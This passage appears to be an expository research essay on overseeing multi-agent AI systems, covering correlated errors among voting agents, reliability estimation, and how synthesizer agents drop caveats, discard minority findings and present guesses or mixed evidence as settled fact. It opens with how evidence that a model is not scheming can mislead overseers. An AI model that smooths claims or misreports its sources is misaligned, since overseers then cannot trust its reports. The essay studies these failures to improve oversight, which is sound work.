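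Combining evidence is even harder when each piece is uncertain. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each offer evidence that a new AI model isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same assumption and are wrong exactly when it is false, the chance is 20%. A reviewer could approve every paper, including its stated uncertainty, and still accept an overall assessment that is far too confident.

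Comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal the problem, because a group can be dependent even when no two of its members are correlated. An agent could select a few key papers so that there is less to combine, but the overseer would then have to trust its selection. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight schemes don't handle this well. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a judge, and the scheme assumes the claim breaks down into a deductive argument, where true steps guarantee a true conclusion. Adding up 40 separate liabilities has that structure unless one contract changes what another means.

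### What a large comparison of agent systems found

A central agent sees all the results, so it could catch errors that reviewers of single parts miss. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of having one. They tested 260 configurations, which combined nine models, five arrangements of agents and six benchmarks. Every arrangement had the same tools and total reasoning budget. The table gives each arrangement's average success rate, and its failure rate as a multiple of the single agent's, calculated from those averages.

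| Arrangement | Success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.466 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined | 0.370 | 1.18 |
| Lead agent with subagents | 0.463 | 1.01 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 0.477 | 0.98 |
| Lead agent, with subagents also exchanging messages | 0.452 | 1.03 |

The study is better known for two much larger numbers, which are that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a lead agent limits this to 4.4 times. These are estimates, based on tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. In the study's statistical model, this measure had no significant effect of its own on success. The numbers can't be ratios of failure rates, because the single agent failed 53% of the time and no arrangement could have failed even twice as often. Kim and colleagues put that ratio at about 1.1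 to 1.3 for whole tasks. Banu finds 17.2 and 4.4 consistent with the theorem but treats them as ratios of failure rates, so the comparison gives the theorem little support.

Independent agents did have a lower success rate than agents with a lead agent, at 0.370 against 0.463. But in the independent condition, a program joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so the gap reflects the difference between some coordination and none. It doesn't isolate the benefit of checking each part, because the lead agent also divided the task and monitored progress.

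Results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, where agents could look separately at regulatory news, company filings and operations, a lead agent with subagents raised success from 0.349 to 0.631, an improvement of 81%. Simply joining the outputs of independent agents improved success by 57%, so most of the gain didn't require anyone to check or reconcile the parts. But in PlanCraft, a benchmark about crafting items in Minecraft, each step depends on the one before, and success fell from 0.568 with one agent to 0.282 with a lead agent and 0.170 with independent agents.

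All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the reasoning budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per trial, shared among all the agents. A subagent that reads five contracts today would use many times that. The averages are therefore weak evidence about current systems. The contrast between financial analysis and PlanCraft probably still holds, because it follows from how the tasks are built.

### A million steps without an error

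In one demonstration, checking every part did make the whole correct, over more than a million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

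MAKER asks each agent for a single move. The agent receives a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Several agents answer the same question, and the system collects more answers until one leads every other by three votes. It discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format, because they are more likely to come from faulty reasoning. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and the full solution had no errors.

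The arithmetic is the same as for the contracts, but with a much stronger check. If an agent is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins a race to a lead of *k* votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If each agent is right on 99.9% of moves, the chance of more than a million correct moves in a row without voting is effectively zero. Accepting a move only once it leads every alternative by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs few extra votes per step.

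This method depends on giving each agent a small step. Two agents that each make one move can easily give identical answers, which a program can count. If each agent made a hundred moves, one mistake would make its answer differ from the others, and the system would need many more answers before enough of them matched. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

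The puzzle also satisfies all four assumptions before the agents start. Its rules define every step. Each agent needs to know only the current position of the disks, not how they got there. Given the strategy, each step has exactly one right move, and making the right move at every step solves the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy because they wanted to test whether agents could carry out a plan, not devise one.

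Voting also requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one. That held for the puzzle. When the researchers ran the model twice on a sample of 10,000 steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. Even so, one step in the full solution needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. If most agents misread a clause in the same way, extra votes would only make the wrong answer more likely to win.

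Meyerson and colleagues also tried having agents propose ways to divide a problem and vote on the proposals. The early results were promising, but the task was multiplying large numbers, which again has exact answers and a known method. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026) still lists as open questions which tasks can be usefully divided and how to preserve the purpose of oversight when they are.

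Parts of the contract job resemble the puzzle. Questions such as the notice period in a given clause or the amount of an exit fee usually have one right answer that depends on a page or two of text, and a program can compare several agents' answers exactly. The company could check those details repeatedly at little cost, so the director's time is better spent checking whether later agreements override earlier ones and whether the finished summary gives the right impression.

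## When agreement among duplicate workers is evidence

Suppose the company wants to know whether contract 12 lets the supplier charge an exit fee, and five subagents read the contract separately. If all five answer yes, the director has more reason to believe that answer than if only one did. How much more depends on how often each agent is right and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

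### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a majority in 1785. In his jury theorem, a group votes between two answers, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same chance of being right, and the voters err independently, so knowing that one is wrong doesn't make it more likely that another is. If each voter is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right if each voter is right less than half the time.

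Suppose the five subagents are independent and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is wrong when three, four or five of them are wrong, which happens with probability

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

The 10 is the number of ways to pick which three agents are wrong, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick which four are wrong. Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%.

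Now suppose that all five agents rely on an old summary of the contracts, and that in 10% of cases the summary is out of date and misleads them all. If each agent also errs independently in one-ninth of the other cases, its overall error rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, so it is still right 80% of the time. The majority is wrong in all of the misled cases and in about 1% of the rest, or about 11% of cases overall.

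| Agents voting | Wrong majority if agents are independent | Wrong majority with the bad summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 10.0% |

Adding more agents cannot bring the error rate below 10%, because they all read the same summary. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that real juries have this problem too. Condorcet's independence assumption requires the latest common cause of all the votes to be the fact itself, such as whether the defendant is guilty. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is usually the evidence that every juror sees, which can mislead them all.

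The bad summary also makes a unanimous vote less reliable. Among five independent agents, a unanimous answer is wrong about one time in a thousand. With the bad summary, it is wrong one time in six, while the majority answer in a split vote is wrong less than 3% of the time. A director who reviewed only the split votes would miss most of the errors.

When agents split the work, a shared cause concentrates errors in fewer runs but doesn't change the average number per run. At the extreme, a faulty line in the briefs might spoil all 40 answers in 2% of runs and none in the rest. That averages 0.8 errors per run, the same as if each answer independently had a 2% chance of being wrong. In duplicate work, the company pays for extra agents so that they can outvote each other's mistakes, and correlated errors remove that benefit.

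### Estimating reliability from disagreements

A simple vote gives every worker the same weight, even though some workers are usually better than others. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each worker's reliability when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose agents A, B and C answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about the contracts, with these results:

| Pattern of answers | Questions |
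|---|---|
| All three agree | 47 |
| A differs from B and C | 11 |
| B differs from A and C | 21 |
| C differs from A and B | 21 |

A simplified version of the method, with one accuracy per agent, works like this:

1. Treat the majority answer to each question as correct for now. A agrees with it on 89 questions, and B and C on 79 each, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 89%, 79% and 79%.
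2. Use these estimates to weigh the votes. The odds that A is right are 89 to 11, or 8.09 to 1. For B and C they are 3.76 to 1 each. When B and C agree against A, multiply their odds to get about 14.2. The chance that they are right is then 14.2 / (14.2 + 8.09), or 64%.
3. Score the agents again, with partial credit. On each of the 11 questions where A stood alone, A gets 0.36 of a point, and B and C get 0.64 each. After similar adjustments to the other questions, the estimates are 88% for A and 75% for B and C.
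4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

On the third pass, A's answer to those 11 questions becomes slightly more likely to be right than the one B and C share. The estimates settle at 95% for A and 70% for each of the others, which gives A a 78% chance of being right when B and C both disagree with it. A's estimate is higher because A agrees with each of the others on 68 questions, while B and C agree with each other on only 58. If the estimates are correct, a simple majority gets about 89 questions right and the weighted vote gets 95. The full method also estimates each agent's errors separately for each true answer, so it can detect an agent that answers yes too readily.

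The method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, which can badly mislead when agents share errors. Suppose A is right 95% of the time, while B and C run on the same model and always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. Over 100 questions, A would agree with them on about 68. The method would rate B and C as perfect and A as 68% accurate. It would then reject A's answer in all 32 disagreements, even though A would be right in almost nine out of ten of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) makes the same point about this whole family of methods, which typically assume that workers' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed.

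### How often AI agents share errors

Agents that run on the same model often make the same choices. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in different runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had given them a subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which simulates light to draw images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

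Most of these examples involve shared tastes, so they are only indirect evidence that agents would misread a contract in the same way. Anthropic also expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different contexts and may run on different models.

Some errors occur in one run but not in others. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same tasks five times each, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Repeating the work can expose such errors. Voting worked in the Towers of Hanoi demonstration because the model's errors differed from run to run.

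Agreement between workers that use different models is weaker evidence than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random guessing would give 33%. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no published link between them. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and designs.

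Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They compared models of similar ability from different developers. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend. Faulty answer keys might explain some of it, since good models tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong together. A better model makes fewer errors, but if the trend is real, a vote catches a smaller share of them.

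In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated how much a vote among different models is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, compared with 0.44 in the example with the bad summary. On this scale, 0 means no link and 1 means the models always err on the same questions.

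A standard formula converts *k* votes with an average correlation *ρ* into an equivalent number of independent votes:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

For the nine models, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The total stays below 1/0.39, or about 2.6, no matter how many models with the same correlation the panel includes.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas simulated independent judges were right about 94% of the time. Unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% if the judges were independent. They were still much more reliable than split votes, where the majority was wrong 37% of the time, so real panels don't exactly match the example with the bad summary. Dawid and Skene's method lowered the panel's accuracy to 70.7% on these sentences and raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on another set.

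People disagreed about many of the sentence pairs, so some of the models' apparent errors may have been defensible readings. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

The correlation between pairs of models also can't show how often all of them are wrong at once, and a vote can't be right in those cases. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The models may also have given different wrong answers to some of these problems, so an overseer would at least have seen them disagree.

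The format of the question also matters. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right. When Chen removed the answer options, there were ten questions that no model got right. A model can guess correctly from a list of options, but a request to find everything a company might owe under a contract doesn't provide one.

### The independence assumption in The Six Sigma Agent

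The strongest reliability claims for voting assume these correlations don't exist. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system intended to meet Six Sigma, a manufacturing standard that allows at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The system breaks a task into small actions, has five agents do each one, groups answers with similar meanings and picks from the largest group. If the vote is close, it adds agents, up to 13 in total. According to the paper, if each agent is wrong 5% of the time, the error rate is 0.11% when five agents vote and 3.4 per million when the system can use up to 13.

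The paper's appendix derives these figures from the formula for independent voters, so they are not measured error rates. For 13 agents, the formula actually gives about 1 error per million, which is within the standard. Patel and colleagues justify assuming independence by the agents' different random seeds, which vary the model's random choices, and by the sampling temperature, which controls how random those choices are. These can make agents make mistakes in different places, but they can't correct errors that the models all learned or that come from a misleading document all the agents read.

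The paper does include a theorem for correlated errors. If the correlation is *ρ*, each agent's error rate is *p* and independent agents would produce a wrong result with probability *P*, the error rate is at most

*ρp* + (1 − *ρ*)*P*.

Patel and colleagues put the correlation between different model families at 0.08. With 13 agents, the first term is then 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, and the second term adds almost nothing. That would be an improvement on a single agent's 50,000 per million, but it is more than 1,000 times the rate the paper claims. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, the limit would be nearly 20,000. Under the formula, 13 agents meet the standard only if the correlation is about 0.00005 or lower. The paper gives a maximum of about 0.99 because of an algebra mistake.

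One of the paper's case studies is a better argument for voting. Five agents looked for limits on liability in a 47-page software licence and split 2–2–1. The system expanded the vote to 13 agents, and nine identified an exception that removed the limit in cases of gross negligence. The other four gave different answers, so agents were probably wrong about this clause far more often than 5% of the time. The disagreement was a useful warning, and a lawyer should probably read such a clause whichever answer wins.

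### What makes agents more independent

One simple measure is to keep agents from seeing each other's answers before they give their own. *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) compared crowd workers who worked alone in parallel with workers who built on earlier answers in writing, brainstorming and transcription tasks. Building on earlier work raised the average quality in all three, though the improvement in transcription was not statistically significant. It also reduced the variety of answers, and poor guesses in transcription misled later workers.

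A question about a contract clause has a correct answer, and a plausible wrong one can mislead the next agent that sees it. If the fifth agent has seen four others report no exit fee, its agreement adds little evidence. A shared message board can help agents improve a draft, but agents whose votes are meant to confirm a fact should post there only after they have answered.

Running the agents on different models helps modestly if the models are about equally good. In one of Chen's tests, errors correlated at 0.80 between repeated answers from a single model and at 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Three different models beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The gain was positive in all 60 ways Chen divided the data, but on a set of maths problems it was smaller and could have been due to chance. Mixing models of unequal quality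 usually lowered accuracy, because weaker models outvoted the strongest. On a hard set of questions, groups of three were on average ten points less accurate than their best member.

Choosing models from different families doesn't guarantee fewer shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models assess true and false claims and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%), and a different way of reading the verdicts reversed that order.

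Their formula shows why. If two agents each have error rate *p* and correlation *ρ*, both are wrong with probability

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two agents each have a 10% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the chance that both are wrong is 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that chance to 3.3%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 7% reduces it to 2.8%. A more accurate agent from the same model family can therefore be a better second reader than a less accurate one from another family.

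Giving agents different sources should help more when the errors come from a shared source. In the voting example, the 10% floor came entirely from the old summary, so having some agents read the signed contracts would remove it. Somebody still has to notice when the sources conflict. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make decisions from reports by four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. In a route-choosing task, Claude Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate as the lies became more frequent, while Sonnet models fell to 62%.

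An agent that works only from old invoices won't repeat an error in the contract summary, but it may make more errors of its own if the invoices are a worse source. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence is in fundamental tension with their competence.

Different briefs help only if they differ in content. Kohli reworded the judges' instructions, reversed the order of the answer options and raised the temperature, but none of these changes made the errors noticeably less correlated. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. These experiments didn't test briefs that themselves contained an error. GPT-5 told its subagent to look up a song instead of a novel, and five subagents with that brief would probably all have returned the song's release year. Giving each subagent the user's original question would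 have let some of them notice the mistake.

An overseer can also look for shared errors directly. Gorbett and colleagues ask models about a claim and its opposite, such as "the contract caps liability" and "the contract does not cap liability". If two models accept both statements, they share at least one error, and the overseer can tell without knowing which statement is true. But if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the shared error.

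Finding those errors requires some correct answers. A lawyer could answer a sample of the questions, and the company could then count how often all the agents were wrong on the same question. Chen recommends measuring this rate rather than correlations between pairs of agents, but a small sample can't establish that the agents never fail together. Chen's data included no joint failures on 130 science questions, which was still consistent with a joint failure rate of up to 3%.

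## What is lost or distorted when results are merged

Whether subagents duplicate work or split it, a synthesizer has to combine their reports into one text. In the contract run, it turns eight reports into one summary. This step can introduce errors even if every report is correct, and a reviewer won't find them by checking the eight reports.

The synthesizer reads the reports, matches overlapping claims, settles conflicts, selects what to include and rewrites it. A language model usually does all this at once and leaves no record of the separate steps. The table shows a typical fault at each step.

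| Step | In the reports | In the summary | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Contract 9 caps late-payment penalties at $20,000, unless the company pays more than 60 days late. | Contract 9 caps late-payment penalties at $20,000. | A caveat dropped |
| Match | Two subagents each found a $75,000 minimum purchase from the same supplier, one in contract 14 and one in contract 22. | The company must buy at least $75,000 of goods from this supplier. | Sources lost |
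| Settle conflicts | Contract 18 sets an exit fee of $40,000. An amendment filed with contract 33 raises it to $90,000. | The exit fee in contract 18 is $40,000. | A conflict smoothed over |
| Select | Contract 27 makes the company liable without limit for lost customer data. No other subagent found such a clause. | (Nothing) | A minority finding discarded |
| Rewrite | Contract 36 probably renews automatically, but the scan lacks the page on renewal. | Contract 36 renews automatically. | A guess restated as fact |

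If contracts 14 and 22 contain separate obligations, the company has to buy $150,000 of goods. The director can't tell whether they do, because the summary no longer shows that the figure came from two contracts. Leaving out contract 27 could cost the company far more, and a synthesizer looking for what the reports have in common could easily leave it out, because its clause appears in only one of them.

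Instructions to the synthesizer don't prevent all of these problems. *SPD-RAG* (2026) describes a system much like the contract run, with one subagent per document. Its merging prompt has rules to preserve exact numbers, names, dates and caveats, but also to discard tangential content and keep a repeated fact only once. The synthesizer still has to decide whether the clause in contract 27 is tangential and whether two purchases of $75,000 are the same fact. The system also merges in stages with the same prompt. If each merge kept 90% of the caveats, only about 73% would survive three merges.

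The prompt in *MAVEN* (2026) has the synthesizer list where all drafts agree, where they contradict each other, and any valuable information found in only one draft. The synthesizer can then either state a contradiction or choose the side with stronger evidence. A synthesizer that chose the lower exit fee for contract 18 could therefore follow the prompt and still leave the director unaware of the amendment.

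### Following a planted marker

*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often information disappears between agents. The benchmark has 900 tasks in software and data engineering, each designed to expose one kind of failure. In 232 of them, the researchers gave one agent a unique marker, such as DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5, and checked how far it travelled through the team.

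They connected the agents in five ways. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a converging layout, several agents send their outputs to one agent that combines them, as subagents do with a synthesizer. For each of these two layouts, the table shows the average share of the route that the marker covered across 45 tasks. For the converging layout, it also shows how many tasks had a marker that didn't reach the end, and how many of those were synthesis losses, in which the combining agent left it out.

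| Model | Chain | Converging | Converging tasks that failed | Synthesis losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 mini | 75.9% | 49.4% | 25 | 11 (44%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 83.9% | 64.4% | 19 | 8 (42%) |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 48.3% | 20.7% | 36 | 22 (61%) |

Across the four models, synthesis loss caused 47 of the 90 failures and affected about a quarter of all runs in the converging layout. In another 22 failures, the marker never reached the combining agent, nearly always because the agent that started with it didn't pass it on. In the remaining 21, a later agent dropped it.

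In one task, three agents reported to a fourth, and one of their reports included requirements to keep raw data for 97 days and to disguise personal details. The fourth agent wrote a plan that covered the data pipeline and the servers but omitted both requirements. In another task, an agent labelled a rule about approved software sources a "Critical Security Constraint". The agent that merged this report with one other wrote a complete deployment file but left out the rule. A reviewer who checked only whether these outputs looked finished would have approved them.

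How agents were connected explained 7% to 40% of the variation in how far markers travelled, depending on the model. When every agent could message every other directly, the markers always arrived. A designer could therefore send strict requirements straight to the synthesizer instead of relying on a subagent to pass them on. That wouldn't help with a finding like the clause in contract 27, which nobody knows about until a subagent reports it.

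Mazumder and colleagues wrote each task for only one layout, so the converging tasks may have been harder for reasons other than layout. They also searched for the exact marker, so an agent that restated a requirement in its own words would count as having lost it. All four models were small, and three dated from 2025 or earlier. The newest, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, lost the fewest markers, and current large models probably lose fewer still.

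### Firm conclusions from mixed evidence

Stronger models still tend to make the evidence sound more settled than it is. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call a conclusion smoothed if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole is weaker or narrower than the conclusion suggests. For each main conclusion in reports by seven AI research systems, one agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted it. A model then rated the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and the researchers treated scores of 3 or more as materially misleading.

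On one set of research questions, 27% of GPT Sol 5.6's conclusions reached that level, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These percentages are rough, because a person who rated some of the same conclusions agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more. The systems were merging web documents rather than subagent reports, but both tasks require a model to combine evidence of uneven quality into one account.

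Some conclusions combined findings that nobody had tested together. Others presented a result from one setting as a general rule, or treated an open question as settled. In the contract summary, "the agreements with European suppliers cap liability" could become "the supplier agreements cap liability". A reviewer who only checks that the citation supports part of the sentence would accept the broader version.

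This happened partly because the agents didn't open most of the pages they cited. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of them and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, and both relied on short search extracts for the rest. A synthesizer that works from brief reports has a similar problem, because it can't restore a qualification that a subagent left out.

Smoothing also hides the places that most need checking. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a checker can receive a polished answer without the earlier doubts that should have prompted a closer look. The director has no reason to ask for contract 36's missing page if the summary only lists the contract as renewing automatically.

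A synthesizer may count a guess as confirmation. In an example from *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026), three agents tried to find out what a character says in a video. One couldn't get the transcript, one found the line through a web search, and one gave the same line from memory. The synthesizer concluded that the search and the memory both confirmed the answer. The paper presents this as a success, and the search did find the quotation. But the third agent had checked nothing, so the answer had only one source.

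### Correct answers that the synthesizer misses

When several agents do the same task, researchers can count the correct answers that an agent found but the synthesizer overlooked. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on each question. A synthesizer called AggAgent then compared the answers and used tools to search the full records of the runs. With the model MiniMax-M2.5, at least one run was right on 72% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but AggAgent was right on only 60%. On DeepSearchQA, where each question asks for a complete set of answers, the figures were 83% and 65%.

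The researchers then read the cases in which AggAgent missed an available correct answer. In 13 of the 19 cases from Humanity's Last Exam, and in 58% of those from DeepSearchQA, AggAgent had found the deciding evidence but misread or ignored it. It failed to find the evidence in only about a tenth of the cases on each test, and plausible but wrong runs misled it in about another tenth. The analysis covers one model and few cases, but it suggests that giving a synthesizer more material won't prevent most of these misses.

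Merging can also produce a correct answer that no subagent had. On one web-research test, AggAgent, running on MiniMax-M2.5, merged eight runs by a weaker model. It got more questions right than the number that at least one run had answered correctly, so it had pieced together some correct answers from runs that were all wrong.

Failed debates give more evidence of agents ignoring what they receive. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 debates in which agents saw each other's answers over several rounds and still ended up wrong. It compared part of this set with 500 debates that ended correctly. Agents made reasoning errors in 35% of the debates in each group. But in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones, agents kept a wrong view of the problem after someone had corrected it. They also agreed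 too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones.

An agent or minority that began with the right answer lost in 13.5% of all debates and persuaded the others in 5.8%. On ethics questions, the figures were 29% and 2%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and larger groups suppressed correct minority answers more often. Giving the agents retrieved documents, however, cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 75% to 36%.

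The agents ran on open-weight models, some very small, and most debates had no synthesizer. Still, a synthesizer that favours the most common answer will also discard correct minority findings. Relying on how confident each subagent sounds doesn't help much either. Pitre and colleagues found that agents grew more confident over the rounds even when they were wrong, and Lee and colleagues found almost no relation between stated confidence and quality on long research questions.

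### How far to trust a single report

Two of Anthropic's experiments show why it is hard to decide how much weight one report deserves. In the experiment with the lying scout, nobody told the agent making the decisions that a source might be unreliable. The researchers compared the agent with two simple rules, one that ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it and one that believed every scout. Newer models generally improved more on the rule that believed every scout than older ones did.

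The other experiment used what psychologists call a hidden profile. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the worse option, but individual agents had extra facts that should have settled the choice in favour of the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option almost every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, but groups running on other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance.

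Studies of people have found that members of a group often don't mention what only they know, or don't press the point once the others agree. This is an argument for having one synthesizer collect everything instead of letting subagents discuss the result and vote. But the synthesizer can use the deciding facts only if they are in the reports. A subagent could also leave out the data clause in contract 27 because it thinks the clause is outside its brief.

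Telling agents to be more sceptical would help with the lying scout but make the hidden-profile problem worse. An agent has to doubt a report that conflicts with the rest to catch the liar, but a group can find the better option only by taking one member's evidence seriously when everyone else seems to agree. Suppose one subagent correctly reports the unlimited liability in contract 27, while another misreads contract 15 and reports an exit fee that doesn't exist. If the synthesizer drops findings that appear in only one report, it loses the real liability along with the false fee, and if it keeps them, the false fee stays in.

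The problem is especially serious in split work, where almost no finding is supported by a second report. The synthesizer has to check the evidence for each finding, for example by asking for the clause, which contract 27 contains and contract 15 doesn't. Anthropic points to human institutions that make similar distinctions, such as courts, which discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness.

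### Merging code and keeping a text coherent

Failures to merge are easier to see in code, where anyone can count how many of the agents' proposed changes become part of the shared program. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, the share of changes that agents merged within 12 hours fell as teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, and it fell steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, teams running on these models opened 876 and 980 changes and left most unmerged, often because they conflicted with other changes. A reviewer can still find those changes in the list of proposals, but can't tell from a summary which findings a synthesizer dropped.

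A high merge rate doesn't guarantee a good result. Most of the newer models achieved one by keeping to separate files, and they still built poor games. Text can have the same weakness if a program just joins finished sections, as CrowdForge did with its paragraphs. In 2016, Hahn, Chang, Kim and Kittur presented the Knowledge Accelerator, a crowdsourcing system they used to explore whether many small contributions could add up to a coherent article when each worker saw only part of it. Software held the pieces together, so no single editor needed an overview. A system with too many reports for one synthesizer to read would need something similar.

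### Reports that keep their doubts

One remedy is to give subagents a report format that makes uncertainty hard to overlook. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), agents mark a question resolved only if the evidence supports the complete answer. If something decisive is still missing after they try the available routes, they mark the question unresolved and keep the partial evidence. When the system has to restart with a new plan, every fact it carries over needs an exact quotation and a source. With this format, the renewal of contract 36 in the contract run would reach the synthesizer marked unresolved, with the reason.

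A confidence score would be less useful because, as *LProp* (2026) points out, it doesn't convey the alternatives a later agent would need to revise the answer. For example, a synthesizer can do less with "70% confident" than with "$40,000 in the contract, but an amendment may raise it to $90,000".

The synthesizer can still ignore the labels, so their effect needs measuring. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) counts how many uncertain statements in medical text keep the same level of uncertainty when a model rewrites them, and how many become definite. A company could do the same count by comparing its subagents' reports with the merged summary. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reviews training methods for merging, but none of them models how uncertain the subagents' claims are.

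Preserving disagreement has some experimental support. Pitre and colleagues recommend protecting minority answers but don't test this. Singha Roy and colleagues tested a related change by having two models rewrite their research reports. They gave the models either instructions to match the strength of each conclusion to the evidence, the full text of the cited documents, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that were materially smoothed.

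| Version | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

The two changes had a larger effect together than either had alone, presumably because a model can follow an instruction to mention contrary evidence only if it has seen that evidence. The main message often stayed the same, but the models added conditions and removed words that made it sound final. The reports also became 30% to 40% longer.

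### Provenance and full records

Provenance would have prevented the confusion between contracts 14 and 22, because each $75,000 figure would have kept its contract number in the summary. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested whether provenance also keeps claims from changing. They took claims that the available Wikipedia evidence neither supported nor contradicted and passed them through five agents, each of which wrote a summary for the next. The agents received only text in one condition, while in the other each claim came with its source, evidence, history and a label showing whether it had support.

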